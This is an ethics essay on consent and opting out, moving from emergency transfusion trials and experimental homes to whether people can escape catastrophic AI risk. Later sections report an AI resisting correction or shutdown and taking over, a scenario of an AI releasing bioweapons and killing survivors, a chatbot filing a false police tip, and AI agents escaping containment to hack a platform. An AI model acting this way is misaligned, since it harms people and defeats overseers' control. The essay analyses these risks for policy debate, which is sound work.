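Investigators in Canada have largely given up on advance refusal for trials of blood transfusion outside hospital. SWiFT Canada compares whole blood with red cells and plasma in injured patients who are bleeding dangerously. Peddle, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*, set out the position of a national network of transport and transfusion services, which supports the trial's procedure and recommends it as a template for other emergency research:

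1. The crew transfuses the patient without asking for her consent to the trial. If she is conscious, they tell her as much as she can take in and wants to know. They also respect any refusal of blood that they know about.
2. They put a bracelet on her with the study's web address and contact details.
3. The hospital receives a letter about the trial with her chart, for her or whoever is making decisions for her.
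4. About a month later she gets another letter, along with the notice that the ambulance service sends to everyone it has transfused. If she has died, her next of kin get the letter.

She can then tell the researchers to stop collecting data about her and not to contact her again. They remove her identity from the data they already have and keep only what they need for the main results and safety.

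Peddle and colleagues call this an "exception from prospective consent with opt-out notification". It differs from opt-out enrolment because the patient learns about the trial only after being enrolled, and from deferred consent because nobody has to get an answer from her. Crews use the American bracelet to identify patients who have opted out, while the Canadian bracelet is used to notify patients about the trial. The two procedures therefore fail different parts of the test.

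| Part of the test | American opt-out bracelet | SWiFT Canada's notification |
|---|---|---|
| She knows | Rarely | Usually, if she survives and the letters reach her |
| She has time | Yes | Yes, but only after the transfusion |
| Refusing costs little | A small nuisance for months or years | Yes |
| The refusal reaches the right people | Only if she is wearing it and staff see it | Yes |
| It stops the exposure | Yes | No; it stops only later data collection |
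| It comes before any harm | Yes | No |

The Canadian letters therefore let patients withdraw only partly from data use, and not at all from exposure. The French nursing home trial and the Birmingham centre go further by deleting data they have already collected. By the time the second letter arrives, a patient may have left hospital, and much of the data about her treatment will already exist. Peddle and colleagues describe crews honouring only one kind of advance refusal, a refusal of blood itself, which doesn't help someone who wants a transfusion but doesn't want to be in a trial.

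Peddle and colleagues argue that deferred consent would be worse here. Many patients die or have no family nearby, so requiring an answer would exclude some of those at highest risk. Hospital staff are not part of the research team, and letting the ambulance service follow patients into hospital would raise problems of privacy and access to records. Families can also read a letter when they feel ready, whereas a researcher might approach them at a bad time. These are good reasons to prefer letters to interviews, particularly because deferred consent could not have stopped the transfusion either. But they do not support the claim that letters respect autonomy "in a retrospective and context-appropriate manner". A letter gives the patient a say only over her data from then on, so transfusing her without consent must be justified by the emergency and the low added risk.

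That case is fairly strong for this comparison. AABB's *No Mortality Difference Between Prehospital Whole Blood and Component Therapy* (2026) reports that an American trial of 1,020 patients found no difference in deaths within 30 days. A patient who would have refused SWiFT Canada therefore probably loses little by being in it. The network also recommends the procedure for other urgent treatments, but it would be much harder to defend for a new drug with serious side effects.

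In the SWiFT team's national survey of 1,000 Canadian adults, 40% found such alternatives to prior consent acceptable, 36% said it would depend on the circumstances, and 23% were opposed. Most agreed that researchers should be able to keep data collected before a withdrawal, which supports the trial's rule on data. Peddle and colleagues also want investigators to reconsider the procedure if unexpectedly many patients opt out. This safeguard is sensible but could easily miss opposition, since people may see little point in opting out once they have had the trial treatment.

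### Why people may withdraw

People who agree to join a trial can usually withdraw later. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, gives participants a right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. The international guidelines of CIOMS, a council founded by the World Health Organization and UNESCO, add that participants who withdraw must not lose benefits they would otherwise be entitled to. The philosopher Joost Mollen gives two reasons for this protection in *Moving out of the Human Vivarium* (2023). The first is that many participants are patients, who might stay in a study for fear of losing their care. The second is that continuing, like joining, is voluntary only if nothing improperly pressures the person into it.

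The right is at least as important for people who never consented, since they are refusing for the first time.

Some ethicists, cited by Mollen, argue that participants in some infectious disease studies and people who receive animal organs should not have the usual right to withdraw, because leaving could endanger others. But a volunteer with a contagious infection could reasonably lose the right to leave an isolation ward and still keep the right to refuse further doses or tests.

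A withdrawal, like a refusal of deferred consent, can stop only the treatment that remains. A relative who objected to PolyHeme three hours after the patient reached hospital could have stopped at most nine of the 12 hours of hospital treatment. Objecting would still have been worthwhile, because a hospital would normally have real blood to give instead. In RESCUE Shock, a small American trial of oestrogen for trauma, patients got a single dose or a placebo within two hours. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* (Wigginton, Pepe and colleagues, 2013) reports that staff told patients or their representatives about the trial 6.55 days later on average, and in one case 51 days later. By then there was no treatment left to stop. Nobody had opted out beforehand or refused further follow-up, but neither fact shows that patients had accepted the drug.

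In trials like this, staff offer survivors choices only about information. *Mechanical versus manual chest compressions in the treatment of in-hospital cardiac arrest* describes a British trial in which survivors could let researchers use their routine health records and send them questionnaires, allow only the use of records, or decline both. Similarly, according to *The association of health status and providing consent to continued participation*, American investigators in trials without prior consent need permission afterwards from patients or their representatives to obtain patients' outcomes. A patient who never replies is therefore excluded from further data collection in the United States, but remains included under the SWiFT Canada procedure.

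### When leaving means losing a home

Participants can also be free to withdraw in good time but have too much to lose by doing so. Mollen examines experimental homes, where researchers test technology on the people living there. At MIT's PlaceLab, a flat full of cameras, microphones and other sensors, participants stayed for a few weeks at most and then went home. In the DreamHûs houses at Delft University of Technology, researchers test insulation, heating and smart devices, and residents stay for up to two years at below-market rents.

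Mollen imagines a participant called Petra. If researchers install a device in her own house and she changes her mind, they remove it and she carries on as before. If they have moved her into an experimental house, she must find somewhere else to live, perhaps in a city with few affordable homes, and pay to move. Moving house in Britain cost about £7,000 on average in 2020. The people who most need cheap rent are the most likely to join and the least able to afford to leave. If Petra lives with a partner who wants to stay in the study, withdrawing might also mean living apart.

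His argument runs as follows:

1. Participants must be free to withdraw without penalty.
2. A resident who withdraws loses her home, which leaves her worse off than before she joined.
3. This counts as a penalty even if nobody intends it as one.
4. The prospect of it also pressures her to stay.
5. Therefore she is not free to withdraw.

A serious objection draws on the bioethicists Owen Schaefer and Alan Wertheimer, whose view Mollen discusses. They hold that participants are entitled only to what researchers promised them for the part of the study they completed. If the researchers offered Petra a cheap house only while she took part, they owe her nothing more when she leaves. An employee who resigns stops getting a salary, which nobody calls a penalty. Petra knew the terms, and would have had to move out when the lease ended anyway.

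Mollen replies that withdrawing should not in itself leave Petra worse off than she was before the study, whatever anyone promised. This baseline works well if Petra gave up a secure flat to join, but less well for a student who was about to leave a rented room and would have needed a new one anyway. Strictly speaking, Petra also lost her old flat by joining, not by withdrawing. If she leaves six months into a two-year lease, withdrawal brings forward by 18 months a move she would have had to make anyway, so it would be wrong to count the whole burden of moving against it.

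The objection succeeds against the claim that Petra should keep her low rent, but it is much weaker against the point about pressure. She can save for a move two years away, but she may be unable to pay a deposit this month, so she might put up with sensors she has come to hate. A paid volunteer who would miss her next fee is also under some pressure to stay in a trial, but she wouldn't lose her home by leaving. Researchers could remove most of the pressure on Petra by letting her stay in her home for a reasonable notice period with the sensors off.

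Mollen considers having researchers find Petra similar housing and help pay for the move, which would largely solve the problem of cost. He prefers to limit experimental homes to short-term visitors who keep a home elsewhere, partly because long-term residents would still have too little privacy. Switching off the sensors would not be enough if the experiment were built into the house. Petra could stop the use of her data, but she would still be living with the experimental insulation in her walls and would suffer if it proved toxic.

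A short stay cannot solve the problem when researchers test technology in places that everyone uses. In *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen argues that such research cannot uphold the right to withdraw without severe changes, partly because it makes people's options depend on one another. One example is experimental street lighting meant to change the mood of people on a night out. Someone who objects can avoid the street unless she lives there, in which case she has the same problem as Petra without having agreed to move in.

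## Whether an individual can leave the exposure to catastrophic AI risk

People who dislike experimental street lighting can usually take another road. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill most of humanity or permanently take control away from it, and it is much less clear how a person who objects to that risk could avoid it. The risk is ambient, meaning that it reaches people wherever they are and whether or not they use the thing that causes it. A person could give up every chatbot and still die in a disaster that AI caused.

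### How much risk needs permission

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

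On the other side, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and suggests that for most it was something other than extinction. This result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since a researcher could worry most about false information and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) takes the danger seriously but is too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

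An objector does not have to settle this dispute, but her objection does require the risk to be more than negligible. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a bridge that has begun to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Similarly, nobody would need to ask permission to release an AI with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

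It is hard to say where between those two figures permission becomes necessary. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that number seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by vast harms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help avert them.

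Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Someone who accepted one release would therefore still need a way to refuse the next.

He also thinks that developers should have to show beforehand that the risk is small, which seems right, since they create it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a 10% estimate can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug. An objector who cannot leave loses very little if Ball is right, but if Hubinger is right, she bears a risk thousands of times greater than any an ethics committee would call minimal.

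### What people can do now

An objector today can stop using AI, keep her data out of training for new models, move somewhere safer, or prepare for disruption. The six-part exit test gives the following results.

| Part of the test | Not using AI | Keeping data out of training | Moving away | Preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows | Partly; other products often contain AI | Only if she finds the setting | She has to guess which places are safer | She has to guess what will fail |
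| She has time | Yes | Yes, except for data already used | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refusing costs little | Less and less | Yes for one setting, no for all of them | No | A little for a week's supplies, a fortune for a bunker |
| The refusal reaches the right people | The company loses a customer but may never learn why | Yes, if the company honours the setting | Nobody receives it | Nobody receives it |
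| It stops the exposure | No | No | Partly, for some catastrophes | Partly, for some catastrophes |
| It comes before any harm | Yes | Yes | Only if she moves in time | Only if she prepares in time |

Giving up AI is hard. Linnet Taylor observes in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that companies are building generative AI into the base layers of ordinary applications, where people would struggle to avoid it. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, finds that withholding data is also difficult. A person may switch off location tracking on social media, but a taxi app still needs her location, and companies can combine several sources to fill in missing data. If she gives up her smartphone, she may lose touch with her community.

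A person who manages to stop using a company's AI products and withdraw her data has opted out of data use, but the company can still train its next model. Even a company that wanted to honour her objection could not shield her alone from an AI that escaped its control.

In a minor incident in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip ended up as spam and apparently did little harm. But neither the police nor the victims' relatives had chosen to involve Claude, and the relatives would have suffered most if detectives had believed the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Nobody in Philadelphia could have refused something they did not know about, and giving up chatbots would not have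 protected them.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

Moving and preparing give some protection, depending on what goes wrong. An attack on infrastructure is the easiest to protect against. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays a news report that executives at leading AI companies expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI, one of those companies, replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable.

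A household with stored water, food, cash and a few weeks of medicine would get through a short outage fairly comfortably. Moving helps if the new house has its own well and a wood stove, but could make things worse if the house depends on a single power line and a distant shop. Avoiding AI might help a little, since a business that can work without it loses less when the internet goes down. Preparation best protects people who are already healthy and have money to spare. A dialysis patient needs electricity, clean water and a working clinic several times a week, and cannot stockpile these.

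An engineered pandemic is harder to prepare for because other people spread the infection. AI could contribute by helping someone design a pathogen, and Häggström notes that OpenAI tests its models for the ability to do meaningful work on biological and other weapons. Withholding one's data from training does almost nothing to reduce this risk, since even a virologist who withheld her own papers would leave the rest of the scientific literature in.

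Supplies and good masks would let a person stay at home for weeks, and a remote island might protect her for longer if boats stopped arriving in time. Both depend on a warning before she is infected. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026), a long-standing sceptic of such forecasts, quotes a scenario with no such warning. In that scenario, *AI 2027*, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and only then triggers them with a chemical spray. To be safe from that, a person would have to isolate herself permanently beforehand. The opt-out bracelet also required people to act in advance, but wearing a bracelet is a much smaller burden than permanent isolation.

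Of the catastrophic AI risks, loss of control is the hardest to escape. A highly capable AI with its own goals might stop people from correcting it or switching it off. Häggström argues that it would not need robots to act in the physical world, because it could persuade or hire people. A lack of machines would therefore not be enough to put a remote valley out of its reach. In the scenario *AI 2027*, drones kill the few survivors of the pandemic, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

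One story cannot show that hiding would always fail. An AI that took over might ignore a few remote villages for years, and people there might live better than people in cities. But they would stay alive only because the AI left them alone, so their refusal itself would not protect them.

The most effective thing one person can do about loss of control may be to reduce the risk for everybody. Gowers describes how the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up research, just after winning a Fields Medal, to work on AI safety. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Everyone would share that benefit, including people who wanted to race ahead with AI development. Tsimerman can lower his own risk slightly by lowering everyone's, but he cannot opt out of it.

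### From a street to a whole society

Mollen and the philosopher Michael Klenk call two options coupled when they could exist separately but a person can no longer choose or reject one without the other. Before the experimental lights went up on the street, for example, a woman could decide separately whether to go out there and whether to join a lighting study. Once the lights are up, she can refuse the study only by staying away from the street.

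A Dutch supermarket chain's plan to test AI that looks for shoplifters has the same structure, because a customer who objects must shop elsewhere. So do tests of self-driving cars, where a person who objects must avoid the roads the cars use. Telling people about the test would let them choose between accepting it and going elsewhere, and they might even consent to one of those options, but they still couldn't refuse the test and keep using the store or the road.

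One objection is that coupled options are common in everyday life. A driver cannot use a toll road without paying the toll, for example, and few people object to that. Mollen and Klenk answer that drivers know about the toll, and that a road built as a toll road takes no free journey away from them. They concede that adding a toll to a free road does couple options. Coupling can therefore occur outside research, which makes the concept easier to apply to AI.

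The idea of opting out fits an attack on infrastructure quite well. People once used banks, water and electricity without any risk from AI-assisted hacking. If that risk is now substantial, they still have a choice, though an unattractive one. They can keep the services and bear the risk, or give up some of them and bear less.

Mollen and Klenk's largest example is a test of geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to reduce global warming. To avoid its effects, a person would have to leave the climate system altogether. The man on Hume's ship could at least jump into the sea, but no life without the exposure is open to her, however much she is willing to give up. The same is true of losing control over AI.

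It is less clear that everyone exposed to AI is a research subject. Taylor says that people are the subjects of a society-wide experiment. Mollen defines real-world research more narrowly, as activities that explicitly aim to learn something. Within such a study, Mollen and Klenk count anyone it affects as a subject, even if nobody observes them. By these definitions, a farmer who died because a company lost control of an AI would have been a research subject if the company was field-testing the AI, but not if it was simply selling it. Since his exposure would be the same either way, the lack of a way out is a better basis for his complaint than the claim that he was in an experiment.

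Mollen and Klenk suggest judging how bad a case of coupling is by how much a person would have to give up to avoid it and by what she must accept if she does not, including how dangerous it is and whether it benefits the public. Avoiding a nightlife street is a small loss for most people, and coloured lights are fairly harmless. To avoid catastrophic AI risk, a person would have to give up ordinary life, and the danger is death. Defenders of AI could fairly point to benefits such as new medicines, which would also reach people who never agreed to the risk. Those benefits might help justify the risk, but they do not enable an objector to avoid it.

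### Asking the survivors

Seeking consent after building powerful AI, as doctors do after treatment in some emergency trials, would be a poor substitute for letting people refuse beforehand. In the worst case, nobody would be left to ask. In a lesser catastrophe, only survivors could answer, and the omission of the dead would be more serious than in a medical trial because the deaths are the main reason to object.

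Survivors' approval also wouldn't show how reckless the decision had been. Suppose one company takes a 1% risk of killing everyone and another takes a 90% risk, and in both cases 95% of people would be glad the company went ahead if things went well (all these numbers are invented). Both companies would get 95% approval in any later survey, because nobody would be alive to answer it if things went badly.

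The first nuclear test, in July 1945, was an earlier gamble of this kind. Häggström recounts that some uncertainty remained beforehand about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists had investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by recommending further work. The test went ahead, and scientists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. People today may be quite content with the decision, but that does not mean the people alive in 1945 gave permission, and almost none of them knew of the possible danger.

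A refusal given afterwards may also come too late to stop anything. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Axios, Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die. A survivor could refuse consent after that, but nobody could act on her refusal. Even the stroke patients in DUMAS could still refuse further scans and most uses of their data.

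A more promising proposal is to seek prior consent to the remaining risk. If each new model adds to the danger, everyone has already borne the risk from earlier releases without being asked, but a company could still ask permission before the next one. However, unlike a patient who wakes halfway through a trial, a person who refused could not end her own exposure unless the company ended everyone's.

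### Whether using AI is consent

Some defenders of AI companies reply that the public has already consented by using the companies' products. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. The journalist Sigal Samuel gives three answers to this argument in Vox.

The first objection is that consent has to be informed, and many users know little about the downsides of these systems, such as how much energy they use. This is true, but a company could partly fix it by telling people more. The objection is also weaker for users who have read plenty about the risk of extinction and keep using the systems.

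Samuel's second answer is that people often use technology under pressure. A worker may adopt a chatbot because she fears falling behind her colleagues, much as Samuel stays on the social network X because journalism seems to require it. This point is much stronger for someone who would lose her job without AI than for someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list, who is under no real pressure.

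Her third answer is the most convincing. Using a particular AI system does not mean agreeing to the building of artificial general intelligence, an AI that could outperform people at all kinds of tasks. In Häggström's example, the passengers chose to get into the taxi and will pay the fare, but they have not agreed to let the driver jump the bridge. Simmons's first condition for tacit consent supports the same conclusion, since a person who asks an AI for help with an email has no reason to think she is being asked to accept a risk to humanity's survival.

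A company could try to meet this objection by asking for consent in its terms of service. Suppose a clear notice said that the subscription would help pay for superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and that subscribing meant accepting the risk. Users who read the notice and subscribed would have a much weaker complaint on their own behalf. But they could not accept the risk for anybody else, and people who declined the subscription would be just as exposed as those who bought it.

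### The individual veto

Perhaps, then, nobody should build dangerous AI until every person exposed to it has agreed. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006, before anyone was asking this about AI, that informed consent cannot work this way for large projects. His argument, part of which Häggström sets out, can be put in four steps:

1. Informed consent gives each person the power to refuse, and so to stop what would otherwise happen to her.
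2. A large engineering project affects many people at once, and it cannot go ahead for some of them and not for others.
3. If each of them can refuse, any one of them can stop the project for everyone.
4. If they cannot each refuse, some people have no way to opt out, and whatever they have been offered is not informed consent.

If a project that affected all 8 billion people needed everyone's consent, and only one person in a million objected, 8,000 people could each stop it. Häggström thinks that a general rule of this kind would have halted the technological progress that has made the world so much richer.

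Hansson gives two further reasons. The first is that nobody can say precisely whom a project will affect. This is a serious problem for a new factory, but hardly one for a risk of human extinction, which affects everyone alive. The second is that people who are asked for consent can accept or reject a finished proposal, when they ought to help work out the alternatives. This applies fully to AI, since a person might object to one company's plan but welcome a slower or more limited version.

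Medical research has already faced the problem in the second step. Patients could not veto the FLUID trial either, but the case for waiving their consent depended partly on the trial's minimal risk. Where researchers cannot offer an exit, they have to keep the danger very low. An AI company that can neither offer an exit nor show that the danger is low would not meet that standard.

One reply to Hansson is to keep the individual veto but limit it to projects with a real chance of killing everyone. This would answer Häggström's worry about progress, because the veto would not have applied to railways, vaccines or power stations. Perhaps only a few projects in history, such as the 1945 nuclear test, would have been subject to it. A ban on the most dangerous AI might well be the right policy, but it would be strange for the ban to depend on whether one person among billions refused consent.

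A veto would also impose risks on other people. If Aaronson is right that AI could protect humanity from other dangers, someone who blocks it exposes everyone else to those dangers without their consent. A patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover could object to the veto on the same grounds that its holder objects to AI. Blocking AI and building it are not exactly equivalent, because a halted project can usually be restarted, while extinction is irreversible. Even so, no policy on AI lets every individual avoid its consequences.

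Häggström accepts Hansson's conclusion that the medical model of informed consent does not suit society-wide projects, but he denies that companies may therefore go ahead without asking anyone. He expects their plans to cause havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society even if nothing catastrophic happens, and he considers it an injustice to everyone to do this without clear democratic consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly criticises companies that praise democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

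Häggström wants the public to decide collectively, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. That would give an objector more say in whether the risk exists than she has as a customer, but she still could not opt out of it. If she lost the vote, she would bear the same risk as the people who had voted for it, and they would need a justification other than her consent for imposing it on her.

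## Collective decisions in place of individual exit

A person who loses a vote on AI risk is in much the same position as a patient who objects to a trial that assigns one treatment to her whole hospital. Neither can opt out individually, so other people decide whether they are exposed. Medical researchers sometimes try to compensate by asking people like the patient for their views before the trial.

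### Consulting the community

In community consultation, investigators discuss a planned trial with people who resemble its future participants, while the design can still change. American rules require it for emergency trials without consent. Largent and colleagues want it to become the default in other trials that waive consent, especially those that noticeably change patients' care.

They hope that consultation can serve some of the purposes of consent. Investigators have to justify the study in plain language to people it might affect, which may discourage them from designing one they would be embarrassed to explain. They can also learn about burdens that an ethics committee would miss. For example, when a panel of people with dementia and their carers discussed an imaginary trial of longer or shorter staff shifts in care homes, members objected to any change that gave residents less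 time with the carers they preferred. In COMPASS, a real American trial of care after a stroke, former patients had the investigators rewrite a handout so that it did not suggest usual care was worse, because they feared that such a message could interfere with recovery.

The dialysis trial TiME stopped early, largely because patients disliked the longer sessions. Its investigators saw the value of consultation mainly in hindsight, and thought it might have improved the trial's design and the way they explained the sessions to patients.

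A recent American trial consulted far more people. It compared ketamine and etomidate, two common sedatives that doctors give critically ill patients before inserting a breathing tube. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes how the team approached the public before enrolling patients without consent at six hospitals.

| Activity | People who took part | Purpose |
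|---|---|---|
| Nine town halls | 156 | Open discussion of the whole trial |
| Nine small-group sessions | 82 | Detailed advice, mostly from people with experience of breathing tubes or critical illness |
| Waiting-room surveys | 789 | Views on the trial and on enrolment without consent |

The team used the advice to revise documents for patients and to train the staff who would approach families. People at the town halls broadly supported the trial and wanted researchers to tell patients promptly that they were in it. Consultation and publicity together cost the hospitals about $113,000, or less than $50 for each of the 2,365 patients. The team did not count the changes it made in response to the consultation, so it is hard to tell how much the public influenced the trial.

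In the survey, 92% of people either agreed with enrolment without consent or were indifferent to it, and the published figure does not separate the two groups. The other 8% were about 63 people. If the trial's patients held similar views, about 190 of them would not have accepted being enrolled this way, and an opt-out bracelet would have protected only those who had heard of it and were wearing one.

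### Why consultation is neither consent nor a vote

A person at a town hall can say what they would want for themselves, but they have no authority to let doctors choose a stranger's sedative at random. Even if all 156 people had approved, they would not have had that authority. Largent and colleagues agree that the people consulted do not give consent on anyone's behalf.

The people consulted also have no veto. Investigators listen to objections and then decide what to do about them. A vote, by contrast, has rules about who may take part and how to count, and its result binds someone. Investigators choose whom to invite to a consultation, and most people don't come. The sedatives team invited more than 200 local groups, but only 238 people attended the town halls and small-group sessions.

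Investigators could therefore use consultation to make an earlier decision look acceptable. Largent and colleagues recommend consulting early, when the team could still give up the waiver, and seeking out people who disagree with each other. The sedatives team also gave six patients full votes on the committee that ran the trial. Those votes gave the six real power over the study, but a patient who arrived unconscious still had no say in her own enrolment.

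An AI company could hold town halls in every country and still build whatever it liked. For the public to have more than a chance to speak, someone accountable to the public must be able to refuse the company permission to build.

### Van de Poel's conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel tried to work out what should replace individual consent when a technology affects a whole society. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is then a social experiment, even if nobody set out to learn from it. This definition of an experiment is broader than Mollen's and would cover an AI that a company was simply selling.

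Van de Poel starts with a proposal by the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger, who wanted informed consent for such experiments. They suggested that where nobody can identify everyone affected, a group with similar interests and exposure could consent for them. Van de Poel asks whether that group would have to be unanimous. If so, one member could block a project, which is Hansson's problem of the individual veto again. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. He also points out that the developers of a new technology may not know what kinds of harm it could do, so the information people need may not exist.

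He therefore asks what would respect people's autonomy in other ways. Working from the main codes of medical research ethics, he arrives at 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, of which these four replace individual consent:

- The people exposed are informed.
- A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment.
- The people exposed can influence how others set it up, run it, monitor it, change it and stop it.
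- They can withdraw.

Approval by a legitimate body replaces each person's consent. Van de Poel recognises that this could allow a tyranny of the majority, in which most people accept a danger that falls on a few. To prevent this, he relies on people's ability to exert influence and to withdraw, along with extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

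He treats each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, so a technology that fails one may still be acceptable.

### When nobody can withdraw

Nobody can withdraw from catastrophic AI risk, so people who lose the vote lack one of the main protections. The remaining conditions therefore have to protect them better than they would need to if people could withdraw.

When people cannot withdraw from an experiment individually, the closest substitute is the collective power to stop it for everyone. Van de Poel requires that those responsible for an experiment be able and willing to change or end it. An objector who lost a vote would remain exposed, but she could keep trying to persuade the others, and her exposure would end if she succeeded.

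Stopping works only if someone notices the danger in time. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI companies, OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

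Van de Poel also wants developers to contain risks as far as reasonably possible and to scale up in deliberate steps, so that mistakes stay small and people learn from them. For AI, this could mean testing a model in isolation, then releasing it to a few users, then to more. The July escape shows that isolation can fail. He also warns against lock-in. If hospitals and banks come to depend on AI for everything, a government may have the legal power to stop it but be unable to accept the harm that stopping it would cause.

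His condition on reversibility is the hardest to meet. He wants people to avoid irreversible harm where possible and compensate for it otherwise, but nobody could compensate humanity for its extinction. Compensation could also fail in a smaller catastrophe. The plaintiffs cite a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

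Stopping and containment can therefore make up for people's inability to withdraw only if the mistakes are survivable. Trial and error is a good way to introduce self-driving cars but a terrible way to test whether a superintelligence obeys its makers. A step that might be irreversible needs approval beforehand, and developers need strong evidence that the risk is very small.

A sceptic could cite van de Poel's own paper for the opposite view. He warns that thrilling but unlikely scenarios distract people from more important problems, and gives the example of "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. He notes that Eric Drexler, who came up with grey goo, admitted that it was not very likely. By contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, according to the complaint.

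### Current proposals as collective exits

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on using AI to build better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model, and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

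The six-part test for an individual's exit also works for a government acting on everyone's behalf. Under Amodei's plan, officials would learn about the danger from risk assessments and evaluators, and the waiting period would give them time to decide. With a legal power to block, the government could make companies obey a refusal, though the country could lose benefits it wants from AI. The refusal would stop only the risk from companies under that country's law, and it would precede the harm only if officials acted quickly enough.

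A government agency's power to block is also a kind of opt-out, because companies would go ahead unless officials objected. If the agency had too few experts or feared a powerful company, its silence would have the same effect as permission. Van de Poel's condition is stricter because it requires a legitimate body to approve the experiment. That seems the better rule for the most dangerous steps, since the people exposed cannot leave afterwards.

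The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei wants to slow down when he should stop. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. By the same calculation, the legal waits would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months.

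That time would be valuable if researchers used it to make the next model safer, or if the public used it to decide against building that model. Amodei would let a "qualified agency" extend the wait substantially, which could make it close to a stop. But he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and Häggström criticises him for adopting even the 60-to-90-day wait only if competitors do the same.

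In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter they signed, asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories know the technology well, but nobody elected them and their letter is not binding. A government would need the means to slow AI down before it could meet van de Poel's condition on stopping.

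On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

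One advantage of a lawsuit over a vote is that a minority can win it. If the law already forbids what the companies are doing, the groups do not need to persuade most of the public. But the judge would decide what the law forbids, not whether people accept the risk. Nobody elected the nonprofits to speak for the public, and someone who wants the new models would have no more say in the result than someone who fears them.

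| Proposal | Who decides | For whom | Could it stop the exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's power to block | American officials, under a law Congress would have to pass | Everyone exposed, though only Americans elect Congress | Yes for new models under American law; no for others |
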